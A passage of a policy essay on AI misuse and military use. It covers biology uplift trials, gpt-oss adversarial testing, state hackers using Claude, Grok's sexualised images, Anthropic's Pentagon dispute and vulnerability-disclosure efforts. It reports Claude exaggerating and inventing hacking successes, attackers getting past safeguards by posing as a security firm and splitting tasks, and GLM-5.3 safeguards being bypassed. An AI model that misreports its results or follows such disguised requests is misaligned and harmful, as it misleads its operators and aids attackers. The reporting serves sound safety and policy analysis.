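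A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but too few people finished for the trial to settle the question. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with so few successes would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. A researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, helped run the trial. METR (2026) reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

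The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain without attracting attention, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. But they could work only during their sessions, and many made limited use of the AI; forty per cent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. The trial also could not test whether AI would lead more people to attempt an attack, because Active Site chose the participants and assigned their tasks.

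### Was it clumsy hands or bad advice?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) gives a less comforting explanation of the result than the common one. Many people read the result as evidence that tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by practice rather than reading, protects the world from amateur bioweapons. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, working for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio with researchers from RAND, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on one task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer before joining them in the laboratory.

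The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that the other 44 had failed at the bench. But many had also requested wrong pieces, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt. The success rate at the bench was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than 12 out of 56 (21%).

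The models had often given wrong advice at the computer stage. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most serious mistakes, and expect a new trial to find more uplift. That seems likely, though the 29 may have been unusually able, in which case better advice would help the other participants less than one would expect from the 41%.

Some tacit skills are much harder to learn than others. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow cells. But only about one in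 17 participants had completed all three core tasks after eight weeks in a well-stocked laboratory, so inexperience was a considerable obstacle in 2025.

Most of the models in the trial were at least a year and a half old by December 2026. Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones by much less than that in general ability, so people can probably now download a better model than any that Active Site's participants used. Trials will always have this problem. The study cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and METR counted four new leading models released while it ran. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and tightening safeguards if the results show a danger. It acknowledges that this works only for releases that a developer can reverse.

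### Biology on a computer, and newer models

AI helped beginners much more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult problems from eight sets of tests. Some could use several AI models, mostly from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, and others could use only the internet. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results.

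The comparison with experts probably makes the novices look better than they were, because the novices had ample time while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Some of the novices also had experience testing language models. The comparison with other novices is more reliable. The models often did better alone than with a person's help. Nearly 90% of participants who used AI reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

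Stronger models appear to help experts as well. Anthropic ran two such trials on Mythos Preview before announcing it, asking biologists with doctorates to plan laboratory work. According to *Section 2*, an online digest of Anthropic's results, people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors in a virology plan, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6. Reviewers considered none of the plans in either trial fully workable. Both trials tested only planning, so they don't show whether the experts would also have done better in a laboratory.

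The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites work showing that current leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Active Site's participants had often lacked accurate guidance. But the accuracy of a model's instructions doesn't show how many beginners could follow them.

Anthropic has decided not to wait for proof. In June 2026 it blocked Fable 5, its public model, from high-risk tasks in biology and hacking. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, treats the model as able to give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic does not think the model has reached the company's threshold for helping to create new ones. Reviewers at MCNAIR urged Anthropic to run more tests with human participants and to have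 independent outsiders assess the risk.

### OpenAI's attack on its own open model

The trials so far tested closed models, whose developers could still change the safeguards. OpenAI faced a harder decision in August 2025, when it was about to publish gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Because attackers would be able to retrain these models, OpenAI's researchers first trained the larger one to stop refusing requests and to become as capable as possible at dangerous work in biology and hacking. It practised tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web search, and it practised breaking into systems set up as hacking exercises.

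Even after this training, gpt-oss generally did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" danger level in both areas. OpenAI concluded that, compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology but would not substantially advance it. These findings contributed to its decision to release the model.

This was a much stricter test than checking whether the released version refuses bad requests. Outside researchers have had more doubts about whether a model is safe enough to release just because it is not much more dangerous than existing ones. Zhang points out that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and that the best models were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. He also quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian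 legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

Using o3 for comparison adds to the doubt. METR notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, so a free model that nearly equalled it was not obviously harmless. The other comparison, with existing open models, was possible only because other developers had already published theirs. Even if OpenAI's conclusion is correct, the release could still be one of many small increases in risk that add up.

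The laboratory trial later gave OpenAI some support, since people who could use o3 were no more likely to complete the core tasks. But Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. OpenAI also tested only what its researchers could achieve with 2025 methods. Casper and colleagues counted more than three million downloads a month of the larger gpt-oss model, and anyone who kept a copy can try better methods on it later.

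### What spies and criminals have gained

In hacking, unlike laboratory work, a model can carry out the attack itself. The best-known example is the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The Chinese state-sponsored group behind it told Claude it was working for a legitimate security company, and divided the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. At the peak of the attack, Claude sent thousands of requests, often several a second, a pace no human team could have matched.

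The group mostly used ordinary hacking tools that anyone can download. Claude exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. In this case, a state that already employs hackers gained speed and saved labour, but did not gain a new kind of attack. Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could use to check its account.

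In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found a malicious program that used an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder. The team linked the program, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. Once inside a computer, the program prompted the model to write commands for gathering files. The hackers could easily have written these commands themselves, so the model probably added little, though it may have made the program harder to recognise by varying the commands. They reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, which could have cut them off.

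Google reported in February 2026 that groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia were using its Gemini model for tasks such as researching targets and writing fraudulent messages. Google had not yet seen any of them gain an ability that fundamentally changed the threat. The report came two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it may not describe what states can do with later models.

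Less skilled criminals seem to gain more. According to Amazon's investigators, the Russian-speaking hacker who broke into more than 600 network security devices in early 2026 looked for login pages exposed to the internet and tried weak passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the devices. When he met better defences, he usually moved on to an easier victim. AI let one person of limited ability attack on a scale that would once have taken a team, but basic precautions still stopped him. The hacker whose logs OALABS obtained had similarly little expertise.

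How much AI adds also depends largely on what the user could do without it. In a 2024 experiment, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent fraudulent emails to 101 volunteers. Of those sent crude mass-produced messages, 12% clicked on a link. The rate was 54% for messages that AI had researched and written for each person, the same as for messages from human experts. AI would therefore have made an expert fraudster's emails cheaper but no more successful, while someone who had been sending crude spam could have caught more than four times as many people.

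### Sexual images

Image generators have caused harm that is easier to attribute to open models. Before these models existed, people could make fake sexual images with Photoshop and simpler face-swapping tools. Kapoor and colleagues mention a Telegram bot that people had used to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. Open models also let people train a generator on photographs of a particular person and share it, so that others could make new images without any skill. Many of these models run on a laptop or a phone.

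The same is true of child abuse material, for which altered open-weight models have become the most common AI tools. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Better detection may explain some of that rise, but it is very unlikely to explain all of an increase this large.

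Kapoor and colleagues think it is too late to stop the spread of the general-purpose image models, because so many people have copies. They recommend acting against versions specially trained to make abusive images, and against the sites that distribute the results. Restricting future models would still have some value, since a new generator may make more realistic images or longer videos.

A closed model can do similar damage if its developer allows it. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs, and Grok often did so in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI controlled the model throughout, but its safeguards failed to prevent this.

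### Terrorism so far, and in forecasts

Individual attackers have used chatbots to prepare for violence. On 1 January 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas, killing himself and slightly injuring seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI made a marginal-risk argument about this case, replying that the model had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings. Federal investigators said that a man who bombed a fertility clinic in California that May had also used an AI chat program to research explosives.

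In both cases the chatbot probably saved time. Neither case shows that the attacker would have failed without it, since people built bombs from published instructions long before AI. Terrorist groups have also used AI to translate propaganda and produce videos. This may help them reach more recruits, but it is hard to measure how many people it has persuaded.

No terrorists are publicly known to have used AI to carry out a biological or chemical attack with many victims. The Belfer Center's pre-mortem, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in October 2026, assumes that a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack has happened and works backwards to its causes. It covers mistakes that governments, AI developers and the sites that distribute their models might make. It ends with two scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur.

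Making the predictions falsifiable is useful, because people usually explain after a disaster why it was inevitable. But the predictions are informed guesses about how an attack would happen, not evidence that one is coming. The same caution applies to Lopez Conte's report for UNIDIR on the spread of open-source AI among armed groups, because a group may obtain a model long before it can do anything new with it.

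The absence of a major attack is only limited evidence of safety. Such attacks were very rare before AI, so several years without one would be unsurprising even if models had doubled the yearly chance. If the chance rose from 1% to 2% a year, for example, there would still be a 94% chance of no attack in three years. Researchers therefore have to rely more on trials and tests to estimate this risk than they do for fraud or hacking.

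### Comparing open and closed models

Most known hacking cases involve closed models, and most known abuse imagery cases involve open ones. Investigators learned about these cases in very different ways, so the counts may not show how much harm each type of model causes.

| Case | Type of model | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | Closed | The developer noticed suspicious use |
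| APT28's malicious program, 2025 | Open-weight, on a hosting service | Ukrainian investigators found the program |
| Break-ins at 600 devices, 2026 | Several commercial services | The hacker left his files exposed online |
| Las Vegas explosion, 2025 | Closed | Police investigated the attacker |
| Grok's sexualised images, 2026 | Closed | The images appeared in public |
| AI-made child abuse images | Mostly altered open-weight | Investigators found the images |

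When a criminal runs a model on his own computer, investigators usually learn of it only if the misuse leaves recognisable evidence, such as an image. They can tell little from a fraudulent email or a stolen password about whether a model helped, or which one. Recorded cases therefore probably understate hackers' and fraudsters' use of open models, though nobody knows by how much.

Hackers seem to have preferred closed models so far, but more of them may switch to open ones if companies keep making their hosted models stricter. The cases from 2025 and early 2026 are too old to show whether this is happening.

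Closed and open models differ more clearly in what anyone can do once the harm is known. Anthropic closed the accounts that the Chinese spies had used, and xAI restricted Grok's image editing in January 2026 after regulators in several countries intervened. People who downloaded open image models in 2022 can still use them to make abusive pictures.

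## What happens when a developer refuses military work

Armed forces usually buy AI by contract, so there are records of which companies refused them and which took the work instead. We can use those records to test fairly directly the claim that someone else will always step in. Google's withdrawal from a drone programme in 2018 and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 are two well-documented American cases. China's army, meanwhile, has adapted models that anyone can download, so it didn't need their developers' consent.

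### Google and Project Maven

In April 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to identify people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. Google supplied some of the software through a contractor, ECS Federal, and tried to keep its role quiet. When the press revealed Google's involvement in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and several resigned. At the start of June, Google said it would not renew the contract. Its executives had played the contract down as a $9 million job, but The Intercept (2018) reported that they expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Google also promised not to use AI for weapons or for some kinds of surveillance.

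Other companies were ready to take over. Rival technology giants had wanted the original contract, according to The Intercept (2019). Anduril, a young defence company, won Maven work before the end of 2018, as Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019) reported. Microsoft and Amazon also took on work for the project. Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, began building the platform soldiers would use to see Maven's results.

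The Pentagon had about a year and a half after Google's announcement to find substitutes for the company's software. Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work.

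Google's withdrawal still hurt the Defense Department. The Center for Public Integrity, which saw internal documents and interviewed senior officials, described the department as "reeling" from the loss and struggling to win over Silicon Valley. One member of the Maven team later blamed Google's resistance for a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, arguing that better AI would have saved them. That is hard to believe, because more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong and nobody has shown that a few more months of work would have changed the decision to strike. But if he is right that Google's refusal slowed the project, the refusal did make a difference.

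The Pentagon eventually replaced Google completely. Every branch of the American armed forces now uses Maven, and NATO bought a version of Palantir's platform in 2025. On its busiest day supporting Ukraine, one American unit used Maven to pass on 267 potential targets. Google dropped its promise about weapons less than seven years after making it. Its employees objected again when it signed a new Pentagon contract in April 2026. Nolan (2026) found in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that they had much less leverage than in 2018.

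### The two uses Anthropic ruled out

Anthropic refused only some military work. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for the armed forces, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). By early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only model from these four companies on the military's classified systems, where it was available through Palantir. The Pentagon used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

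Anthropic's terms ruled out two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. Its chief executive explained why in a public statement (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and Amodei argued that AI could now combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore not prevent mass surveillance. Amodei thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day be essential to national defence but that current models were too unreliable to control them.

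In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to the Pentagon's AI contracts. The same month, American forces used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon said an Anthropic executive had later questioned this use. Anthropic denied it, and later suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

Officials told Axios that the military could not be expected to argue over individual uses with a supplier. They also feared that Anthropic might disable its software. A commander would have good reason to reject a supplier who could do that during an operation. But Anthropic's contract already included both of its exceptions, and the company said it had no remote "kill switch".

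Hegseth gave Amodei until 27 February to accept. Officials threatened that if Anthropic refused, they would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of Pentagon work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. Amodei pointed out that officials were treating Claude as both dangerous and indispensable. He refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

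### What the rivals agreed to

The Pentagon had a replacement under contract almost immediately. xAI had agreed to put its Grok model on classified systems by 23 February, and OpenAI signed on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. Google followed in late April. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz had called the demand for all lawful use "highly unusual language" in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, but it became standard within about two months.

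The contracts were not identical, however. The table draws on OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and, for Google, on Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI, February and March | Google, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | National security work, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes | All lawful uses |
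| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance | Google opposes mass surveillance, but critics say its wording does not bind the Pentagon |
| Autonomous weapons | None without a human in control | No independent control of them where law or Pentagon policy requires a human | Google opposes them without "appropriate human oversight", with the same doubt |
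| Control of safeguards | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google, which adjusts them at the government's request |

OpenAI said its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's. As written, its weapons clause is weaker, because it applies only where existing rules require human control, and some of those rules are the Pentagon's own policy. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not weaken the clause. The agreement's better protection is a technical one, which is that the model runs only in the cloud, so a drone that has lost contact with its base cannot use it. A drone with a working data link could still receive targets that the model had chosen.

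OpenAI added the clause on domestic surveillance on 2 March, after criticism of the original deal. The Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate contract. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he had no confidence in the language. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he is not a neutral critic. But another former Pentagon official worried that the word "intentional" might permit surveillance that officials could describe as incidental.

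Contract papers that journalists obtained through a lawsuit suggest that the Pentagon wanted more. One version called for models with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI said this was a draft and that it had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation. If OpenAI is right, a supplier could still bargain successfully over safeguards.

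Google seems to have got weaker terms than OpenAI. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that the company could not veto any use. OpenAI may have got better terms because it negotiated when the Pentagon urgently needed a second supplier, whereas by April it had several. The public row over Anthropic probably helped OpenAI too.

### The supply-chain label in court

On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label officials had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Under the designation, the Pentagon would stop using Claude, and other contractors could not use it in their Pentagon work, although they could still use it elsewhere. Anthropic told the courts that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars as a result.

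The Pentagon used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California struck down one designation on 27 August as "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines a supply-chain risk more broadly than the law in the California case.

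Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work as the government needs. The majority held that Anthropic does this whenever it trains limits into a new version of Claude, even if its intentions are good. The majority also rejected the claim that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its views on AI safety, finding that the company lost the work because it refused a contract term.

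Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", she concluded that Congress meant secret, hostile acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Her warning matters for OpenAI because its contract lets it keep full control of its safeguards and update them, which is much the same power that the Pentagon objected to in Anthropic's case.

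On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November, and the label stays in force until a court decides otherwise.

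### How far the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon took days to sign new suppliers but months to move its work off Claude. On 6 March it ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, by 2 September. On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's Maven platform had switched months earlier. The armed forces kept using Claude during the transition, including while the United States was at war with Iran.

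Michael said that soldiers preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. He had a strong motive to say this because he had helped bring about Anthropic's exclusion, and no independent comparison is public. Another official said that he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems, but he blamed the government's restricted software, which does not let him build AI agents or connect a model to his email.

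The Pentagon also learned not to depend on one company, and Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it. With eight suppliers under contract, officials could much more quickly replace the next one that refuses. Anthropic had unusual leverage in February because its model was the only one on the classified networks, and no company is likely to have that leverage again soon.

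All this concerns work that Anthropic was willing to do. The Pentagon has replaced Anthropic as the supplier, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has obtained either of the uses Anthropic refused, partly because the systems are classified. No public evidence shows that any of the new suppliers' models has controlled an autonomous weapon or helped with mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI said the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it.

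### Armies that need no supplier's consent

An army that downloads a model does not have to negotiate with its developer. In June 2024 researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, described a system called ChatBIT in a paper. They had trained Meta's open-weight Llama 2 on about 100,000 military dialogues to answer military questions and help process intelligence. Reuters reported on the paper that November. Meta said the use was unauthorised because its licence prohibited military applications, but that one outdated model hardly mattered given how much China was spending on its own models.

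Meta was probably right that ChatBIT had little military value. The training set was small, and the paper did not say whether the army had put the system into service.

A few days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. It soon made the same exception for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Until then the clause had mainly restrained Western defence companies, which obey licences because they can be sued.

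A licence gives permission to use something on certain conditions. If the user breaks them, the owner can cancel the permission and go to court. Against a foreign army, that remedy fails at almost every step:

- The owner has to discover the breach, but the army runs its copy in secret, on its own computers.
- A court needs jurisdiction, and states can often claim immunity from lawsuits in other countries.
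- Someone has to enforce the judgment, and a Chinese court is very unlikely to order the Chinese army to delete a useful model.
- It is not settled that copyright protects model weights at all, and a contract binds only those who accept it.

A user's copy of a model keeps working even if the developer cancels the licence. Anthropic hosts its models, so it could bar companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, though some state hackers still gained access. Amodei said the ban had cost the company several hundred million dollars in revenue.

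China's armed forces now have capable Chinese models. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in Chinese military procurement records. That October Reuters described patents, tenders and research papers on military uses of DeepSeek's models. The state arms maker Norinco had shown a vehicle that it said could carry out support missions autonomously using DeepSeek, and researchers in Xi'an said their system could assess 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds. These documents are evidence of what the armed forces want to buy and what their suppliers advertise, but not of how well any of it works in combat.

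DeepSeek's earlier licence had also forbidden military use, but the company published R1 in January 2025 on terms without that restriction. Since then, Chinese officers have had little need for American open models. An American company that stopped publishing weights today would therefore deny China's army much less than it would have in 2023.

The Pentagon has begun to see the same attraction in open models. Michael described them as a new effort for the department, and the companies that signed in May included Nvidia and Reflection, which both develop them. Officials saw a risk that Anthropic might change its model or switch it off, and the developer of an open model can do neither to a copy the Pentagon holds. But that copy will not improve, so an army that uses downloaded models still depends on somebody publishing better ones. The appeals court remarked that the Pentagon could not rely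 on AI systems "trapped in amber".

### What refusing achieves

Both Anthropic and OpenAI think democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves. Amodei called this existentially important, and OpenAI argued that American forces need strong models because their potential adversaries are adopting AI too. The companies disagreed about whether a developer should sign a contract if it cannot get firm limits. OpenAI's choice resembles the one offered to Williams's chemist, who could take a weapons post himself or leave it to someone more zealous. By signing, OpenAI kept its staff and safeguards inside the system. Google's looser contract is some evidence that a less demanding supplier was available.

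Accepting a military contract to influence how AI is used helps only if the company is prepared to say no later. OpenAI says it could end its contract if the government broke the terms. After the September ruling, a company that did so might receive the same label as Anthropic. The public might also never learn about objectionable uses on classified networks.

Refusal had some effect in both American cases. Google's withdrawal unsettled the Pentagon, and its promise not to work on weapons held for more than six years. Anthropic's refusal led to six months of disruption and made the limits on military AI a public issue. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that the Pentagon had offered Anthropic terms that used some of the company's own wording during the negotiations. OpenAI then published limits that sounded much like Anthropic's.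 Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, so some people at the companies that replaced it still believe developers may set limits.

But the effect faded quickly. Google's terms in April were looser than OpenAI's in February, and the penalties imposed on Anthropic give other companies a strong reason not to copy it. The Next Web interpreted the May contracts as a message that the Pentagon will replace any AI company that sets limits. On this record, other companies replaced Anthropic almost completely in ordinary military work, but it took months. Their terms partly matched Anthropic's at first, then moved towards what the Pentagon had wanted all along.

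Legislation would avoid the problem, because a rule that binds the armed forces applies no matter which company supplies them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, wants Congress to guarantee the human operator of an AI weapon about five seconds to consider each decision. One officer told Manson that he had approved Maven's suggestions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." In late April, Congress was still far from passing any such rule.

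The military cases probably make developers look more replaceable than they are for other kinds of misuse. The Pentagon is a rich and lawful customer, and three of Anthropic's competitors already had contracts with it before the dispute began. Companies do not compete to supply terrorists or fraudsters. If one developer refuses to help them, they have to get around another company's safeguards or wait for an open model that is good enough.

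## Whether delay gives defenders time to prepare

Criminals have lately had to wait only months for a good enough open model. People who favour using that delay accept that dangerous capabilities will spread whatever developers do. They would still restrict a new capability for a while, so that defenders can prepare before attackers have the same tools.

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should treat the first appearance of a new AI capability as a warning and strengthen their defences before it spreads. A new capability first appears in a few expensive models, then becomes cheaper to reproduce. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer". She argued that governments could stop the spread permanently only through increasingly intrusive controls,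 because people would need less and less computing power to reach the same ability.

Bernardi and colleagues made a related argument in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent. A society can make harmful use less likely, stop it from doing damage, or repair the damage afterwards. To counter voice-cloning fraud, for example, police could pursue the fraudsters, banks could hold unusual transfers for a day, and insurers could repay victims. None of these measures requires control over any model. AISI likewise describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

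How much a delay helps depends on how long defenders need to prepare. If they start as soon as a capability appears, each month they have it before attackers do removes one month of vulnerability, until none is left. With a seven-month head start, a browser maker that needs one month to prepare is ready in time. A hospital that needs 24 months to replace old equipment is vulnerable for 17 months instead of 24.

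### An unwinnable battle

Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, thinks governments should largely stop trying to restrict models. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for a world where everyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. The hacker in the OALABS logs used models that were already out of date, and Uren thought the hacker could have done as well with Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own machines.

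The security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a draft guide, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. He considers it impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models and recommends concentrating on the consequences. He also thinks AI currently favours attackers in computer security and may do so for some time.

Uren is probably right about routine hacking, because people have already downloaded models that can help with it. His argument is weaker for the most advanced skills. When he wrote in June, AISI had found no open model that matched either Mythos model, and the first to do so came out in November. Even if developers can't keep these skills from attackers forever, they can delay their spread. Uren's own advice, to improve security across government and industry, also depends on delay, since he calls that work "a heavy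 lift".

### What Glasswing found and what people repaired

Project Glasswing was the largest attempt so far to use such a window. Anthropic reported on 22 May that, in the first month, most of its partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software, and together they had found more than 10,000. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

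Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of the serious ones by trying to reproduce them. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75.

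Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public, and some repair flaws without announcing it. Many were also overwhelmed. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws, of every severity, that it has reported to open-source projects. The table compares two versions of this count. Coopersmith (2026) shared the first with a security mailing list in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gave the second in November.

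| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Two days after the second count, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The share of repaired flaws had doubled since May, but the backlog had tripled. Maintainers had repaired about three flaws a day. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported no more.

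That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Anthropic does not hear of every repair and many of the remaining flaws are minor. Outsiders have also had trouble checking the figures. In June, VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, noticed that Anthropic's public ledger listed only 27 repaired flaws, although Anthropic had counted 88 published advisories.

Companies repair their own code much faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to repair over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic thinks they were faster largely because they did not have to go through volunteers. The head start therefore helped organisations with paid security staff far more than it helped the volunteers whose software many of those organisations use.

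Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme at the Aspen Institute, concludes that the main difficulty is now checking and repairing flaws rather than finding them. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and the median time to repair one fully has risen from 32 days to 43. Aspen Digital criticises American officials for putting more effort into restricting models than into helping the operators of critical infrastructure. It also warns that giving those operators AI tools without people trained to check the results would only produce noise.

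When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them, as Baptista and Chen reported. This is a fair criticism of Glasswing, which left out most small organisations. But Z.ai gave attackers the same tool. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. They wrote on 29 September that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

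### The patch gap

Repairing a flaw can put users in danger for a while, because the repair tells attackers where the flaw was. With open-source software, this happens in five steps:

1. Someone finds a flaw and tells the maintainers privately.
2. The maintainers write a fix and add it to the public source code.
3. An attacker compares the old code with the new and works out what was wrong.
4. The maintainers send out a new version of the program that includes the fix.
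5. Users install the new version, sometimes months later.

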